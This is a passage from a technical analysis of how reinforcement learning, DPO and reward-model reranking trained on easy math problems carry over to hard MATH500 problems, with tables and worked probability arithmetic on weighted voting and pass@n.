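The seven runs share only two starting policies, so an unusually high starting count would make the gains in several runs look smaller at once. Still, missing labels are unlikely to explain the small gains, because runs with the labels did worse.

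Sun and colleagues conclude that PRM rewards help more than final-answer rewards on hard tasks. PPO with the PRM solves more of the hard problems than PPO with every true answer, 39 to 28 with PRM800K and 42 to 35 with MetaMath. But PPO on easy questions alone also beats the runs with every answer and comes within two problems of the PRM runs.

When PPO also trains on hard questions with true answers, it solves fewer hard problems but the same number of easy ones (100 with PRM800K and 121 with MetaMath). The harm therefore doesn't seem to come from having fewer attempts at easy questions.

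Rare rewards are part of the difficulty. PPO made 256,000 attempts at about 11,500 training questions, or about 22 per question. If the policy solves a question in 1% of attempts, it has an 80% chance of never earning the reward for that question. But a lack of rewards should leave accuracy on hard questions roughly unchanged.

A decline suggests that some of the rewards were misleading. ProcessBench's annotators found that solutions with right answers contain faulty steps more often when the problems are harder, so rewarding final answers on hard questions may reinforce more bad reasoning. Nobody has checked whether this happened in these runs.

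Iterative DPO further complicates the case for the PRM. Trained only on easy MetaMath questions, it solved 128 easy and 42 hard problems, the same as PPO with the PRM on all questions. The best result on hard problems therefore didn't require hard training questions. Adding hard questions without their answers to DPO's training data lowered the number of hard problems solved from 42 to 28 (10.7% of the hard problems). The drop is probably too large to be due to chance in which problems were tested, but it isn't clear how the hard questions could have caused it, given the stated rule for choosing pairs.

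Training on solutions to hard problems didn't help much either. Before any reinforcement learning, 7B generators trained on MetaMath solutions to easy problems solved 39 hard problems, while those trained on solutions to hard problems solved 40 and those trained on all levels solved 36. With PRM800K solutions, the counts were 32, 34 and 26.

### Reranking on easy and hard problems

Reranking improves accuracy on the hard problems. The table gives results for the PRM800K models with 1,024 solutions per problem, where Sun and colleagues paired each generator with an OPRM of the same size.

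| Models | Problems | Majority voting (%) | Weighted voting (%) | Gain (points) | Relative gain | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Easy | 56.8 | 63.2 | 6.4 | 11% | 1.31 |
| 7B | Hard | 19.2 | 24.1 | 4.9 | 26% | 1.34 |
| 34B | Easy | 68.5 | 74.4 | 5.9 | 9% | 1.33 |
| 34B | Hard | 26.4 | 32.6 | 6.2 | 23% | 1.35 |

The evaluator adds about 13 solved hard problems for the 7B pair and 16 for the 34B pair, close to half of its total gain in each case. These gains are much less likely to be due to chance than the gains of two or three problems from reinforcement learning. However, the MetaMath models showed no such gain on hard problems.

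Sun and colleagues say that weighted voting has a larger advantage on harder tasks, but that depends on the measure. In percentage points, the 7B pair gains more on easy problems, and the 34B pair gains only slightly more on hard ones. With fewer than 512 solutions, both pairs gain more points on easy problems. The relative gain is much larger on hard problems, partly because the baseline score is lower there. The same caution applies to the large relative gain at level 5 that Singhi and colleagues found with their written checks.

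The last column uses odds, the number of problems solved divided by the number not solved. Comparing odds adjusts for low starting scores and for the limited room to improve near 100%. By this measure, the evaluator helps about equally on easy and hard problems at both model sizes. This is good evidence that its usefulness for reranking carries over to hard problems, though it doesn't show that evaluators work better on hard problems than on easy ones.

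Weighted voting also keeps improving with more samples on the hard problems. Going from 512 to 1,024 solutions adds about 1 point for the 34B pair on those problems, compared with 0.3 points on the easy ones. Even best-of-n slightly beats majority voting on the hard problems (27.0% against 26.4%), but it trails on the easy ones, which is why the two methods looked equal overall.

PPO improves a single greedy attempt on hard problems much less than reranking improves results from many samples. The 7B PRM800K generator solves 32 hard problems with greedy decoding, about 50 with majority voting and about 63 with weighted voting. The PPO policy solves 39 with greedy decoding. The generator's samples therefore already included many correct solutions that PPO didn't make likely enough to appear in a single attempt. The reranking experiments also used the stronger OPRM, which may explain some of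 the difference.

Combining levels 4 and 5 could hide a difference between them. MATH500 has 128 problems at level 4 and 134 at level 5, and level 4 is closer to the training problems. The models that Kordi and colleagues trained on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, got much worse from the middle of the difficulty range onward. The results for evaluators are more encouraging. Sun and colleagues plotted them by level and report that reranking with OPRMs performs well at all five levels. They didn't break down the reinforcement learning results by individual level, so we don't know how many of the few additional hard problems solved are at level 5.

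### Three reasons a hard problem stays unsolved

After weighted voting, the 34B pair still fails on about 177 hard problems. For some of these, none of the 1,024 solutions is correct. For others, correct solutions exist but are too rare to win the vote, or the evaluator scores them too low.

**No right solution.** Sun and colleagues plotted pass@n by level. At level 1, almost every problem has a right solution once the sample is large enough, but many level 5 problems still have none, so the curve stays well below 100%. If each attempt has probability p of being right, the chance of at least one right solution in n attempts is

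1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 1,024 attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution is 64% for a problem that the generator solves once in a thousand attempts and about 10% for one that it solves once in ten thousand. The generator also picks each token from only the 20 most probable candidates, so it can never write a solution that needs a less likely token.

Weighted voting can fail when too few solutions are right. If 5 solutions reach the right answer and 20 reach the same wrong answer, the right answer wins only if the average score of its solutions is more than four times that of the wrong ones.

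| Average score, 5 right solutions | Average score, 20 wrong solutions | Total, right | Total, wrong | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 2.0 | Right |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Wrong |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 6.0 | Wrong |

In the middle row, the evaluator gives the right solutions three times the score of the wrong ones, but the wrong answer still gets the higher total. Sampling more solutions doesn't help if the two answers keep appearing in the same proportion. With 50 right solutions and 200 wrong ones, the right solutions' average score must still be more than four times that of the wrong ones for the right answer to be chosen.

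Squaring the scores before adding them can help. If all solutions with the same answer have the same score, the right solutions then only need to score more than twice as high as the wrong ones. In the middle row, the totals become 0.45 and 0.20, so the right answer wins. Higher powers lower this threshold further, but they make weighted voting more like best-of-n, where one overrated solution can decide the result.

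Pass@n can therefore exaggerate what weighted voting could achieve. Among 1,024 solutions, a right answer that appears once in a thousand attempts gets about one vote, while a wrong answer that appears once in ten gets about 102. To win, the right solution would need a score over a hundred times the average score of the wrong ones. Such ratios occurred in the polygon problem, but the ratio in the hallway problem was only 2.9. In the geometry experiments, Yue and Qu found that most of the right answers weighted voting missed in the pool were missed because they were rare.

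In the last row, the evaluator scores the right solutions lower than the wrong ones, so the right answer would lose even with equal numbers of votes. Squaring the scores would make the result worse, and fixing it requires a better evaluator.

One way to detect this problem is to check how often the highest-scoring solution is right. Yue and Qu compare this rate with what random scores would achieve, which is the share of right solutions in the pool. With 5 right solutions and 20 wrong ones, random scores would put a right one first 20% of the time. An evaluator that did so 40% of the time would provide useful information, even though its top choice would be wrong more often than right.

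No one has published a breakdown of the 177 failures into these three groups, but the pass@n curves offer some evidence. The 34B generator is well ahead of the 7B one with a single sample. Its lead shrinks as n grows to 1,024, and the smaller model eventually finds right solutions to nearly as many problems. The larger model's lead in majority voting on hard problems, about 69 solved against 50, therefore probably comes mostly from producing right solutions in more of its samples.

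### Starting accuracy and room to improve

How often the generator already solves a problem also affects how much training can add. Suppose training doubles the odds of a right answer. If the starting accuracy is p, the new accuracy is

2p / (1 + p).

Doubling the odds of a correct answer raises a solve rate of 40% to 57%, a gain of 17 points. But it raises 88% only to 94%, 5% to 10%, and 0.1% to 0.2%. Problems that the policy sometimes solves therefore gain the most, while those it nearly always or almost never solves gain less.

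Llemma started at 28% and 44% accuracy on the easy problems, which was in the favourable range, and at 12% and 15% on the hard ones. By late 2026, the hard problems were the ones in the favourable range. The policy that Agnihotri and Kapoor trained with their calibrated reward started at 88% on the easy problems and about 58% on the hard ones, and its odds of a correct answer improved by a factor of about 1.3 on both.

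Low starting accuracy doesn't fully explain Llemma's small gains on hard problems. PPO with the PRM multiplied the odds of solving easy problems by 2.1 with PRM800K and 1.5 with MetaMath. If the odds on hard problems had risen by the same factors, Llemma would have solved about 28 and 15 more of them, instead of 7 and 3.

Some of that shortfall may arise because an average solve rate doesn't show how success is spread across problems. A starting policy that solves 39 of 262 hard problems could have a 15% chance on each, or a 50% chance on 78 of them and no chance on the rest. Doubling the odds of solving each problem would add 29 solved problems on average in the first case but only 13 in the second. The level 5 pass@n curve suggests that the real distribution is closer to the second case, with many problems that the policy almost never solves.

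Reinforcement learning may do little for the hardest problems even when the reward can rank failed attempts. Agnihotri and Kapoor's policy failed all eight attempts at 823 of its 5,584 training problems, where a final-answer reward gives it nothing to learn from. They trained it on these and other problems it usually failed, using a learned reward that gives partial credit. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose slightly, but the share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts stayed at 85%.
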